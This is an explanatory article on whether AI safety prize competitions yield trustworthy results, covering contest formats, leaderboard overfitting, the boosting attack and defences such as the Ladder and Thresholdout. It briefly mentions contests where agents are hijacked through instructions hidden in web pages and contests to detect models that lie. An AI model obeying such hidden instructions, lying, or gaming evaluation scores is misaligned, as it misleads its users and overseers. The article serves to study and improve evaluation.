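# Can open prize competitions produce trustworthy progress on AI safety problems?

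## What is an AI safety prize competition, and what would make its results trustworthy?

In an AI safety prize competition, an organiser sets a problem in making AI systems safe, invites outsiders to work on it, and pays for the best answers. The task may be to detect when a model lies, get past a model's safeguards, build safeguards that withstand attacks, or supply an idea that researchers lack. Recent prize pools have ranged from $50,000 for lie detectors to $300,000 for attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as browsing the web. Competitions vary in how open they are, as some organisers let anyone sign up, while others screen applications or admit only university teams.

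### Four formats

Competitions differ mainly in how the organiser decides who wins. A *scored contest* ranks entries by a number the organiser computes on test data. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), for instance, teams built detectors to distinguish a language model's lies from its honest statements.

An *attack contest* pays people to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened one in which contestants try to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in web pages the agents read (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

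In a *defence contest*, entrants submit safeguards or robust models and are scored on how well these resist attacks. In *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, Sahai, Goyal and colleagues describe a tournament in which five university teams built coding assistants that had to stay safe and five others built bots to attack them.

In a *judged prize*, a panel decides the result, without an automatic score. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gives $20,000 at its own discretion to the method that most improves its understanding of a problem about neural networks, under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

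Organisers often combine these formats. The Alignment Research Center offers a discretionary prize alongside others that depend on score alone, and in Amazon's tournament half of the teams competed in attack and the other half in defence.

### Why offer a prize at all

Unlike a grant, which funds a plan, a prize pays for a result. The organiser does not have to guess beforehand which team or method will succeed, and can refuse to pay for work that falls short. In *Aletheia's Quest*, an entry could win a ranking prize only if it beat all four of the organisers' baseline methods. Contestants instead bear the risk that their work will go unpaid, and some drop out. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that competed, counted 30 teams that signed up and 19 that submitted anything.

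Prizes also reach people no laboratory would have thought to hire. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. This advantage may be shrinking, at least for attacks. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

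The scientific argument for contests is that they test every entrant's method on the same data with the same scoring. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes what usually happens in physics without a contest. One paper reports algorithm A on one dataset, another reports algorithm B on a different dataset, and nobody can tell whether A is the better algorithm or had the easier data. To find out, a researcher would have to rebuild both, which requires expertise as well as the software.

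Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, that once a test is public, its questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memory. A contest can give hundreds of teams a new task at the same time, before this happens. Sculley and colleagues wrote the paper as staff of Kaggle, the contest platform that Google owns, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Their list of contests that went wrong, some of which are described below, helps offset that concern.

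### A scored contest from start to finish

The organiser first collects and labels cases. In a contest to build lie detectors, each case is a transcript of a model's answer, labelled as a lie or not. The organiser then splits the cases into training data and test data. Contestants use the training data and its labels to build their detectors, while the organiser keeps the test labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) sets out the classic design, in which contestants receive the test cases without labels and submit a guess for each one. Many newer contests, including *Aletheia's Quest* and the Alignment Research Center's contest, hide the cases too. Their contestants submit code, which the organiser runs on a machine with no network connection.

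Contestants then go through a long stretch of trial and error, in which they submit an entry, see its score, change something and submit again. *Aletheia's Quest* accepted a new entry every half hour. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, each team could submit 50 entries a day in the first phase and 10 a day in the second, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), a notice from AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest.

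These scores appear on the *public leaderboard*, a ranking that everyone can see during the contest. It uses only part of the hidden test data. DrivenData, another platform, generally uses between a third and a half, according to a staff member in *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?* The rest of the hidden data is the *private test set*, and contestants see their scores on it only after the contest closes.

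Shortly before the deadline, each team chooses which of its entries will count. Kaggle usually allows two, according to Packt's handbook for contestants, and the Alignment Research Center allows one. The choice matters because the entry with the best public score may not have the best private score.

The organiser then computes the final ranking, and contests that use the same terms do this in different ways. Kaggle normally ranks entries on the private part of the test set alone. In the contest that DrivenData's staff member described, the final score came from the whole test set, including the part that had given contestants feedback for months. The Alignment Research Center's rules are stricter than either. Entries in its contest make predictions about randomly generated neural networks, so AIcrowd can generate new networks from a secret seed after the deadline and run each team's chosen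 entry on those.

Organisers check that entries followed the rules before paying prizes, and these checks can change the result. In the first week of *Aletheia's Quest*, one team scored 0.90 while EleutherAI stood at 0.71, but the organisers later disqualified the leading entry because it relied on a stronger model than the rules allowed. AIcrowd runs automated checks on every entry and passes doubtful ones to a human reviewer, but an entry can appear on the leaderboard while its review is still open. Winners of the Alignment Research Center's contest then have 14 days to return their documents, normally including proof of identity and address, before they are paid by bank transfer.

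### What the hidden data can and cannot reveal

The hidden test data is a *holdout*, which the organiser keeps out of training and uses to estimate how well a model does on unseen cases. A model can memorise its training data, so a high score there means little. Holdout scores are more informative, as long as nothing about the holdout has influenced the model.

Repeated submissions weaken that condition. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a contestant who keeps whatever raises the score is partly fitting the entry to those particular cases. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, and it can happen without any dishonesty. For example, in a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting Higgs bosons in simulated particle collisions, one team tuned its settings semi-automatically against the public leaderboard and led it. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that the team came eighth on the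 private data.

The usual measure of overfitting is the *score gap*, an entry's score on the reused or public test data minus its score on data that gave no feedback. An entry that scores 91% on the public data and 88% on the private data has a gap of 3 points. If the private cases happen to be harder, every entry's score can drop even though nobody has overfitted. An entry whose score drops much more than the others' is more likely to be overfitted.

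A holdout also has a limit that secrecy does not remove. Holdout data usually come from the same source as the training data, and their value as evidence depends on that. Sculley and colleagues explain that patterns from the training data will therefore also hold in the test, whether or not they have anything to do with the real problem. They may not hold outside the contest, where the data can differ in kind from the contest's data. This difference is called *distribution shift*. For example, the practice data for *Aletheia's Quest* included a model insisting that Fiji is a brand of bottled water. A detector that catches this sort of lie may miss an agent that leaves a failed step out of its report.

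### How much of a lead is luck

Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time in the long run, and an organiser tests it on 1,000 cases. It will not score exactly 90%, because some samples of 1,000 are kinder than others. The typical size of the error, the standard error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 0.95 percentage points. In roughly 19 samples out of 20 the score will land within two standard errors of the truth, between about 88% and 92%. With 400 cases the standard error grows to 1.5 points. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

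If two entries score 90.0% and 89.5% on the same 1,000 cases, the leader got five more cases right. Only the cases that one entry got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If there are 65 of these, the leader was right on 35 and the runner-up on 30. A fair coin tossed 65 times gives a split at least that uneven about three times in five, so the two entries may well be equally good. With the same rate of disagreement, the organiser would need about 10,000 cases for a half-point lead to pass the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance.

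Leaderboards still rank entries in a strict order, and prizes follow that order. The Alignment Research Center's contest offered $50,000 for first place and $20,000 for second. But under its rules, when two finalists are statistically close, AIcrowd generates extra test cases to separate them.

### Four tests of trust

A contest result can fail in several ways, and fixing one problem often doesn't fix another. Four questions cover most of these problems. Is the score accurate for the data it describes? Does it hold on new data and against new attackers? Does it measure the safety property that matters? Can anyone use the entry?

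The main threats to accuracy are chance error and adaptive overfitting, and an organiser can estimate both statistically. After the Higgs contest, researchers redrew the test cases at random many times to see how much the ranking changed. First place was stable. Second and third could have changed places, but both were clearly ahead of fourth.

A score can be perfectly accurate in this sense and still fall sharply on new data. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest to find signs of extraterrestrial intelligence in radio recordings, where the organisers had inserted artificial signals into real background noise. The code that made the signals stored numbers at a lower precision than the recordings did. Entrants could use this tiny difference to pick out the artificial signals without knowing anything about what a signal looks like. A private test set doesn't expose this flaw, because it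 has the same flaw itself. An entry that exploits it does equally well on the public and private sets, so its score gap is zero.

Safety problems add another difficulty because the new cases may come from an opponent. Unlike radio noise, which does not change in response to the detector, an *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A fixed list of old attacks is therefore a weak test of a safeguard. In Amazon's tournament, attacking bots held live conversations of several turns with defending assistants. The ACTION Institute, a cybersecurity research centre with members on the winning defence team, contrasts this format with static benchmarks. It is a harder test, but it covers only the attacks that five teams devised.

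Statistics helps least with judging whether the score measures the right property. *Aletheia's Quest* counted any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie. EleutherAI objected that this leaves out the intention to mislead. Under the contest's definition, a model is lying if it openly says it will give a deceptive answer for an exercise and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The Alignment Research Center had a milder version of this problem. It wants methods that work out a network's average behaviour from its internal weights, since running a network many times may never expose a rare and dangerous action. But its contest scored entries on accuracy for a given amount of computation, and the best entries in the first phase mostly relied on variations of running the network on sampled inputs. The organisers changed the shape of the networks for the second phase to give the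 other methods a better chance.

Whether an entry gets used also depends on things a ranking may leave out, such as running cost, legal permission, and whether anyone but the winner can operate it. Competition rules can address some of these. Cadenza Labs, for example, made every submission public under an open-source licence and gave detectors 30 minutes to process 400 transcripts. Even so, rank is a rough guide to usefulness. Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu finished 45th in the Higgs contest, but their software, XGBoost, became one of the main tools in Kaggle contests. They had released it early on and helped other contestants use it, including some in the top ten.

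## How can repeated scoring against a hidden test set mislead?

An entry's score on a few thousand hidden cases is a good estimate of how it will do on new cases from the same source. This holds even for a thousand entries, as long as the contestants choose them all before seeing any scores. Once early scores influence later entries, the scores are no longer guaranteed to be good estimates, and a contestant who knows nothing about the problem can climb the public leaderboard.

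### Entries chosen before any feedback

An entry's true accuracy is the share of cases it would get right if the supply of cases never ran out. The organiser estimates it from n test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the test score misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2 exp(−2ε²n).

This holds for any entry, however it works, if the test cases were drawn at random from the source and nobody used them to build the entry.

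With k entries there are k chances for a score to go wrong. The probability that at least one does so cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most

2k exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)). For 4,000 cases and 1,000 entries, ε is 0.036, so with 95% confidence all 1,000 scores are within 3.6 percentage points of their true values. The margin would be 2.1 points for a single entry and 4.7 for a million, so extra entries widen it slowly. Having fewer test cases widens it much faster, and with 400 cases the margin for 1,000 entries is 11.5 points.

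Even the smaller margins are large compared with the gaps between the top entries on a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt compared the ten best public entries in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, using 8,400 private cases. They used a paired test, which compares entries case by case and is much more sensitive than Hoeffding's inequality. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the other nine entries differed significantly from the leader.

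The bound does apply to a well-run private test set. Contestants choose their final entries before they see any private scores, so luck on the private cases cannot have influenced those entries. If 500 final entries are scored on 8,000 private cases, all 500 scores are within 2.5 points of their true values with 95% confidence.

### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality works because an entry's score on a randomly drawn test set is rarely far above its true performance. But if a contestant uses earlier scores to build an entry, the entry depends on which test set was drawn, and its score on that set may be far above its true performance.

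The bound still holds if we count every entry the contestant might have submitted under every possible run of scores, because that list does not depend on the test set. But the list is enormous. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 random entries, keeps or discards each one according to its score, and combines the ones that remain. There are 2^1,000 ways to choose which entries to keep. With k = 2^1,000 and n = 4,000, the margin is about 30 points, which is nearly useless when a coin flip scores 50%.

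### Climbing a leaderboard with random labels

Blum and Hardt used a procedure they call the boosting attack to show that leaderboard scores can mislead, which a useless bound alone doesn't prove. Suppose a contest has 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which count for the public leaderboard. The attacker runs the procedure without looking at any of the cases.

1. Fill in all 12,000 answers by flipping a coin, submit them, and note the public score. Do this 1,000 times.
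2. Keep only the submissions that scored above 50%.
3. For each case, take the majority answer among the submissions that remain, and submit the result.

A normal approximation shows how far this gets. On 4,000 labels, a coin-flip submission scores 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0079, or 0.79 points. About 500 of the 1,000 submissions land above 50%. The upper half of a bell curve has its average 0.80 standard errors above the centre, so the 500 survivors average

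50 + 0.80 × 0.79 ≈ 50.63%.

Each survivor is therefore right on any one public label with probability 0.5063. Of 500 votes, we expect 500 × 0.5063 ≈ 253.15 to be correct, which is 3.15 more than half. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.25) ≈ 11.2, so the majority is right unless the count falls more than 3.15 / 11.2 ≈ 0.28 standard deviations below its average. Treating the count as normally distributed, the majority is right about 61% of the time.

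The final submission thus scores about 61% on the 4,000 public labels. It scores about 50% on the other 8,000, because the public scores carried no information about those labels and the surviving guesses are still random there. The gap is 11 points, or 14 standard errors, even though the attacker has learned nothing that would help with a new case.

Blum and Hardt prove that the attack produces a gain of order √(k/n), but they don't work out the constant. The calculation above agrees with their result. In general, the majority is √(k/(πn)) standard deviations ahead, so when this lead is small, the gain is about 0.22 × √(k/n). They also simulated the attack with the same numbers of public and other labels. An ordinary leaderboard showed a strongly inflated score for the final submission, while its accuracy on the remaining 8,000 labels stayed close to a half.

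Only the ratio of submissions to labels matters, so small test sets are especially vulnerable. With 400 public labels, 1,000 submissions reach about 81%. An attacker can do better by also using the losing submissions, because reversing every answer in a submission that is wrong 51% of the time makes it right 51% of the time. The sample code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reverses the losing submissions instead of discarding them, so all 1,000 count in the vote. The same approximation then gives about 65.5% on 4,000 labels.

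The attack works even if the attacker doesn't know which labels are public. Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding error exceeds roughly 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here, and Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote. Hiding the test cases and asking entrants for code doesn't stop the attack either, because a program can give each case an arbitrary but repeatable answer. Making 1,000 submissions would take about three weeks at the rate *Aletheia's Quest* allowed, which was one every half hour.

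Few contestants would submit coin flips, but a sincere contestant follows the same three steps when merging the variants that raised the public score into an *ensemble*, a predictor that combines the outputs of many models. The variants presumably have some real skill, but selecting them by public score makes the ensemble look more skilled than it is.

The harm depends on which cases decide the prize. If only the private test set counts, the coin-flip entry finishes at 50% and wins nothing. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a paper on exploiting contest scores, therefore advises organisers to rank contestants only on cases that never contributed to feedback. In the DrivenData contest described earlier, however, the final score covered the whole test set, so the coin-flip entry would finish at (0.61 × 4,000 + 0.50 × 8,000) / 12,000 ≈ 53.7%, about eight standard errors better than chance.

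### The Ladder

A private test set protects the prize but leaves the public leaderboard as misleading as before. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that stays roughly accurate even when contestants adjust their entries in response to it. The organiser chooses a step size η, say one point. The algorithm compares each new entry's score with the contestant's best displayed score. If the new score is better by more than η, the contestant sees it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the old score stays up, and the contestant learns only that the new entry did not beat it by more than η.

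The Ladder leaks little because a contestant can make only a few clear improvements. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of η a contestant can improve at most about 1/η times. A list of the submissions that brought an improvement, with the score displayed for each, is enough to reconstruct everything the contestant has seen. That list fits into about (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. Blum and Hardt then apply the union bound to every entry the contestant could have submitted, as in the failed attempt above. The number of bits grows in proportion to log k with the Ladder, whereas it can grow in proportion to k with an ordinary leaderboard.

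A larger step leaks less but makes the display coarser. At the best compromise, the displayed score differs from the true accuracy of the contestant's best entry by an amount of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The Ladder makes no promise about the other entries, and this is what makes the result possible.

The formula is not reassuring for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, it gives about 0.16 before any constant factor, which is more than the boosting attack gains against an ordinary leaderboard. The formula is more useful when there are many more submissions. At a million, it gives only 0.18, while the boosting attack on an ordinary leaderboard would recover practically every public label.

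In simulation, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, requiring a new entry to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between the two. They also adapted the attack to keep every submission that raised the displayed score. The final score was still no more inflated than the luckiest of k random submissions would be. In a run of 1,000 random scores, only about seven set a new record, so the attacker has few submissions to combine.

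Honest contestants appear to lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt used it to re-score 1,785 entries from the photo contest, two of the top ten changed places in the private ranking and three moved in the public one. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, though, so the result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but cannot show that it helps. Blum and Hardt also suggest that many contestants already behave as if the Ladder were in place. Someone who reacts only to clear improvements in score learns no more from the leaderboard than the Ladder would reveal.

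Hardt later found a way to extract more information from the Ladder. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy cases can get many of them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few more with each new entry. The total keeps beating the record whatever the random part does, so the Ladder keeps releasing new scores and the attacker has plenty of votes again. Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. It also improves the guaranteed error bound from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

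Adding noise to the scores also hides small improvements. In Hardt's simulations, noise about three times as large as the chance error already in a score was enough to neutralise most of the attack. On 4,000 labels that is about 2.4 points, so a contestant could not see a real improvement of half a point.

### When the test set is small

Biomedical contests often have data from only a few hundred patients and no prospect of more. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, tested the Ladder under these conditions, and it failed. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each and split them about equally between training, public leaderboard and final test. They then shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could predict them.

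Their attacker submits 1,000 models, each using a single measurement, and notes the last one that the Ladder showed as an improvement. That model's measurement fits the public outcomes well by chance. The attacker keeps it, pairs it with each of the other 999 in turn, notes the last improvement again, and so on. After ten rounds and just under 10,000 submissions, the public error had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, but the expected error on the final test data was still close to 1.

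Overfitting also grew from round to round when Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran the attack on brain-scan data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, again with shuffled outcomes. It was reduced by stricter thresholds for displaying an improvement, and by a modified Ladder that randomly redraws the test cases several times and displays the average score. With ten redraws, the noise made it hard to tell where the last improvement had occurred. An attacker can still average the noise away by submitting the same model many times, so they also wanted organisers to cap submissions or reject duplicates.

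They expected few contestants to be so aggressive. Still, detectors in *Aletheia's Quest* had 400 transcripts to process, so that contest is closer in size to the Alzheimer's data than to Kaggle's photo contest. A safety contest can easily end up with a small test set, since someone has to produce and label every lie or harmful request in it.

### A holdout that researchers can reuse

The Ladder deals only with leaderboards. Researchers also use holdouts for other purposes, such as choosing which measurements to feed into a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a procedure called Thresholdout for this wider use. The researcher works freely with the training data but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout.

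For each question, such as "how accurate is this model?", Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the researcher gets the training answer and learns only that the holdout answer is close to it. Otherwise, the researcher gets the holdout answer with noise added, and the procedure deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

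The noise keeps any single holdout case from having much influence on the answers. This property, called differential privacy, was originally a way to protect individuals in a database. Here it prevents the researcher from learning the quirks of individual test cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can be exponential in n, the number of holdout cases, provided that the number of large disagreements between training and holdout results stays below roughly n².

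In one experiment, a common way of building a model produced a misleading test score without any attacker. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated researcher looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest correlation in training, and combined them into a simple classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on the ordinary holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

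With Thresholdout, the same procedure produced an estimate that was valid to within the 4-point threshold. Dwork and colleagues then gave 20 of the measurements a weak relation to the label, and the researcher could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout. They used milder settings than their proofs require, however, so the experiment shows that the method worked on these data but does not test the formal guarantee.

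Dwork and colleagues summarise a limit on such methods, proved by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman and then by Thomas Steinke and Ullman. If an adversary knows the true source of the data and chooses each question based on earlier answers, then under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method that runs in a reasonable time can accurately answer many more than n² questions, where n is the number of test cases. For 4,000 cases, that is 16 million questions. Smaller numbers are not necessarily safe, since an ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by 11 points after 1,001 submissions. The Ladder avoids the limit by tracking only the best entry so far and giving no new answer about the rest.

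### Contests with more than one criterion

That solution works only if there is a single best entry. Contests for safeguards usually need at least two measures, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful ones but be useless. So the organiser must also score how often a model answers harmless requests, and different users will weigh the two scores differently.

Suppose one safeguard lets through 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 90% of harmless ones. A second gets 40% of each wrong, and a third lets through 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones. The first is best for someone who cares only about stopping harmful requests, the second for someone who weighs the two errors equally, and the third for someone who cares only about answering harmless requests. Each safeguard therefore holds a record, and a leaderboard that serves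 all three users has to release information about all three safeguards.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) calculates how large a test set must be to track the best score under any weighting of the criteria when contestants submit k entries and react to what they see. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size is of order log k, as it is with a single score. But the multiplier on log k grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once there are about as many criteria as log k, up to a constant, the required size is of order √k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, so the test set might have to be many times larger.

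A contest that reports one figure for harmful requests and one for harmless requests therefore stays in the log k regime. The danger grows when the organiser breaks the results down further, for example by eight kinds of harm and two kinds of harmless request. Someone choosing a safeguard for a medical chatbot would want this breakdown. Withholding the scores and naming only the leader under each weighting helps little, since with enough criteria the requirement is still of order √k. Combining all the criteria by one fixed formula, and showing only the result, returns the contest to the single-score case.

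These results concern the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four real benchmarks for language models. For each benchmark, they chose two existing models that tended to fail on different questions. They created thousands of random "routers", each of which used an arbitrary rule to send every question to one model or the other. They could score a router from the published results without running either model. Finally, they combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in the boosting attack.

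The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's score only when it set a new overall record. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Each benchmark had 250 trials, and each trial randomly divided the questions into reused and fresh sets. The experiment counted *false winners*, final entries that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones.

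| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, task-level feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

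No final router came first on the fresh questions in any trial. The leaderboard's best score was also less accurate with task-level feedback than with a single score. In the worst tenth of trials, it was off by at least 8.4 points with task-level feedback and at least 4.1 points with a single score, averaged across the benchmarks.

The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. The attacker received scores for almost 13,000 random routers per trial with task-level feedback, but almost never received any feedback with a single score, because hardly any random router could beat the existing models overall. LiveBench shows that a single score offers no protection when the test set is small. Only two or three random routers per trial set a record there, but three-quarters of the trials still ended with a false winner. With 204 questions and 2,048 attempts, luck was probably enough to produce one.

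Requiring a clear margin of improvement, as the Ladder does, helped less with task-level feedback. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut the rate of false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-level scores. Larger margins reduced the rates further, but they can also hide real progress.

Allouah and Duchi study an attacker who submits thousands of random routers solely to exploit the feedback, and they leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the same problem. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found little severe overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle contests, which is fairly reassuring about contests with a single score. It is less reassuring about a safety contest that publishes a separate score for every kind of request, because contestants there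 have many more ways to set a record by luck.

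## How much do contestants overfit to leaderboards in practice?

Contestants overfit very little in ordinary scored contests. In the largest study of the question, Roelofs and colleagues found that even top entries in Kaggle contests usually lost less than a point on data that contestants had received no feedback on. Larger drops do happen, but most come from tiny test sets or a change in the data. Evidence about contests in which AI agents do the work is scarcer and more worrying.

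### 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle suits the question because it normally splits its test cases at random into a public and a private part, so an entry that generalizes should score about the same on both. Roelofs and colleagues collected 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 34 of these the score was plain accuracy, which allowed the closest analysis, and they examined those 34 at three levels of detail.

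Plots of every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy show the two rising together and staying nearly equal in 33 of the 34 contests. Under heavy overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. The exception was a robotics contest whose organisers confirmed that the public and private cases differed in subtle ways.

Overfitting should be worst among the top 10% of submissions by public score. In the four contests with the most submissions, the largest gap between public and private scores in this group was about one point. The top entries in an insurance contest did about a point worse on the private data. In a speech recognition contest, the top entries did slightly better, which overfitting cannot explain.

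Finally, they asked how often chance alone would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. For each submission, they calculated how unevenly a random split would divide its mistakes between the public and private parts. In most of the four contests, large gaps were more common than random splits would produce. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, because a team has no scores to react to before its first submission.

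This last test detects very small effects. The insurance contest had 198,856 test cases, so a one-point gap is about four times the 0.24 points that chance typically produces. But even the first submissions in that contest had more large gaps than chance predicts, so feedback probably explains only part of the difference. The test also treats submissions as independent, but many teams build on the same software, so one quirk of the split can shift all their scores together.

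In most of the 34 contests, the average score gap across all submissions was between −2 and +2 points, and the gaps were spread about evenly around zero, as chance would produce. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one was the robotics contest and three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 test cases, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so they provide much less information than recordings from 4,000 people would. A contest on lie detection has the same problem if thousands of transcripts come from a handful of models.

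Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum, though they say a reliable recommendation needs broader research. With 10,000 cases split equally, chance alone still typically produces a gap of 0.8 percentage points between the public and private scores of an entry with 80% accuracy. Safety contests such as *Aletheia's Quest* can have far fewer cases.

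The result may not hold more widely. For the other 86 contests, Kaggle published only total scores, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate how much of a gap was noise, although the plots looked similar. More importantly, the private cases decide the prize in a normal Kaggle contest, so contestants have good reason to distrust the public score. Gabor Melis, who won the Higgs contest, credited careful nested cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on some of the labelled data and testing on the rest, with a further split inside each round for choosing settings. If an organiser pays for the public score, contestants lose this reason to be careful, and the Kaggle evidence is little help in predicting what they will do.

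A small average gap also doesn't mean the ranking is reliable. Suppose 100 teams have true accuracies around 90%, all within half a point of each other, and there are 5,000 private cases. Each private score has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a team can move dozens of places by luck. Kaggle contestants call this a "shake-up" and often take it as a sign of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues decided not to measure rank changes because luck can cause them when scores are close.

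### Years of reuse on ImageNet

A typical contest lasts only a few months, whereas researchers spent years choosing methods by their scores on the same images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

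The better models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the others did. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback to draw on. The result therefore suggests that the new images were harder, which is distribution shift rather than adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues caution that the two are hard to separate when a test set is built from scratch. The replication also covered only two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and most of the models were of the same type.

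The result is reassuring for a prize that goes to the best method, because the ranking held. It should also reassure organisers who keep one hidden test set for several years, as the ARC Prize for machine reasoning did. But the score itself may be a poor forecast, since a safeguard that fails on 5% of the contest's attacks could fail on 16% of a slightly different set.

### Why the worst case is rare

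The boosting attack can gain 11 points on 4,000 labels with 1,001 submissions, and popular Kaggle contests receive many more. Yet real contestants gain little from feedback, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

One reason contestants overfit less than the union bound allows is that their models are similar. The bound treats each entry as a separate chance to be lucky, but two entries that give nearly the same answers share nearly all their luck. Suppose two equally good entries are each right on 90% of 4,000 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on about 720 cases, and luck typically separates their scores by √720 / 4,000, or 0.67 percentage points. If exactly one is right on only 80 cases, the typical gap is 0.22 points, so picking the higher-scoring entry inflates the winning score very little. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model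 Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that the possible overfitting also shrinks as the number of answer categories grows. ImageNet contests have 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 cases and its score reveals little about the labels. On a test set of 4,000 images, an attacker who combined 1,000 random submissions by voting would raise accuracy from 0.1% to less than 1%. Having many categories helps less when a decent model has already narrowed each image down to two or three likely labels. It also can't explain the Kaggle results, because many of those contests asked yes-or-no questions. Safety contests often ask them too, such as whether a statement is a lie.

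The remaining explanation is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that contestants react only to clear improvements. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) made a related argument about researchers who gradually stop using old results, and proved error bounds for them that are better than the worst case. These assumptions are plausible for people with limited time and memory, but may not hold for a program that stores every score and can easily combine them all.

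### What caused the largest drops

The clearest case of adaptive overfitting is the Higgs contest, where Lubos Motl's team tuned its settings to the public leaderboard and fell from first place to eighth. Each team had to choose how many collision events to select as likely Higgs decays. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin plot Motl's score against this number, and the public curve has a sharp peak that the private curve lacks. The team had admitted to the tuning, which is evidence that it caused the drop.

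The contest had more than 500,000 test events, far above the suggested minimum of 10,000. But the scoring formula gave most weight to a small region in which entries discard nearly all the background events, so the score depended mainly on far fewer events. The top ten scores were also close together, which is why a modest drop in score meant a fall of seven places.

Small samples explain some of the other large gaps. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) studied 15 years of Kaggle contests and found that public and private scores differ on average by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This average counts differences in both directions, including those due to luck, so it isn't an estimate of overfitting. One of the largest gaps was in a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. The contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable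 from random guessing.

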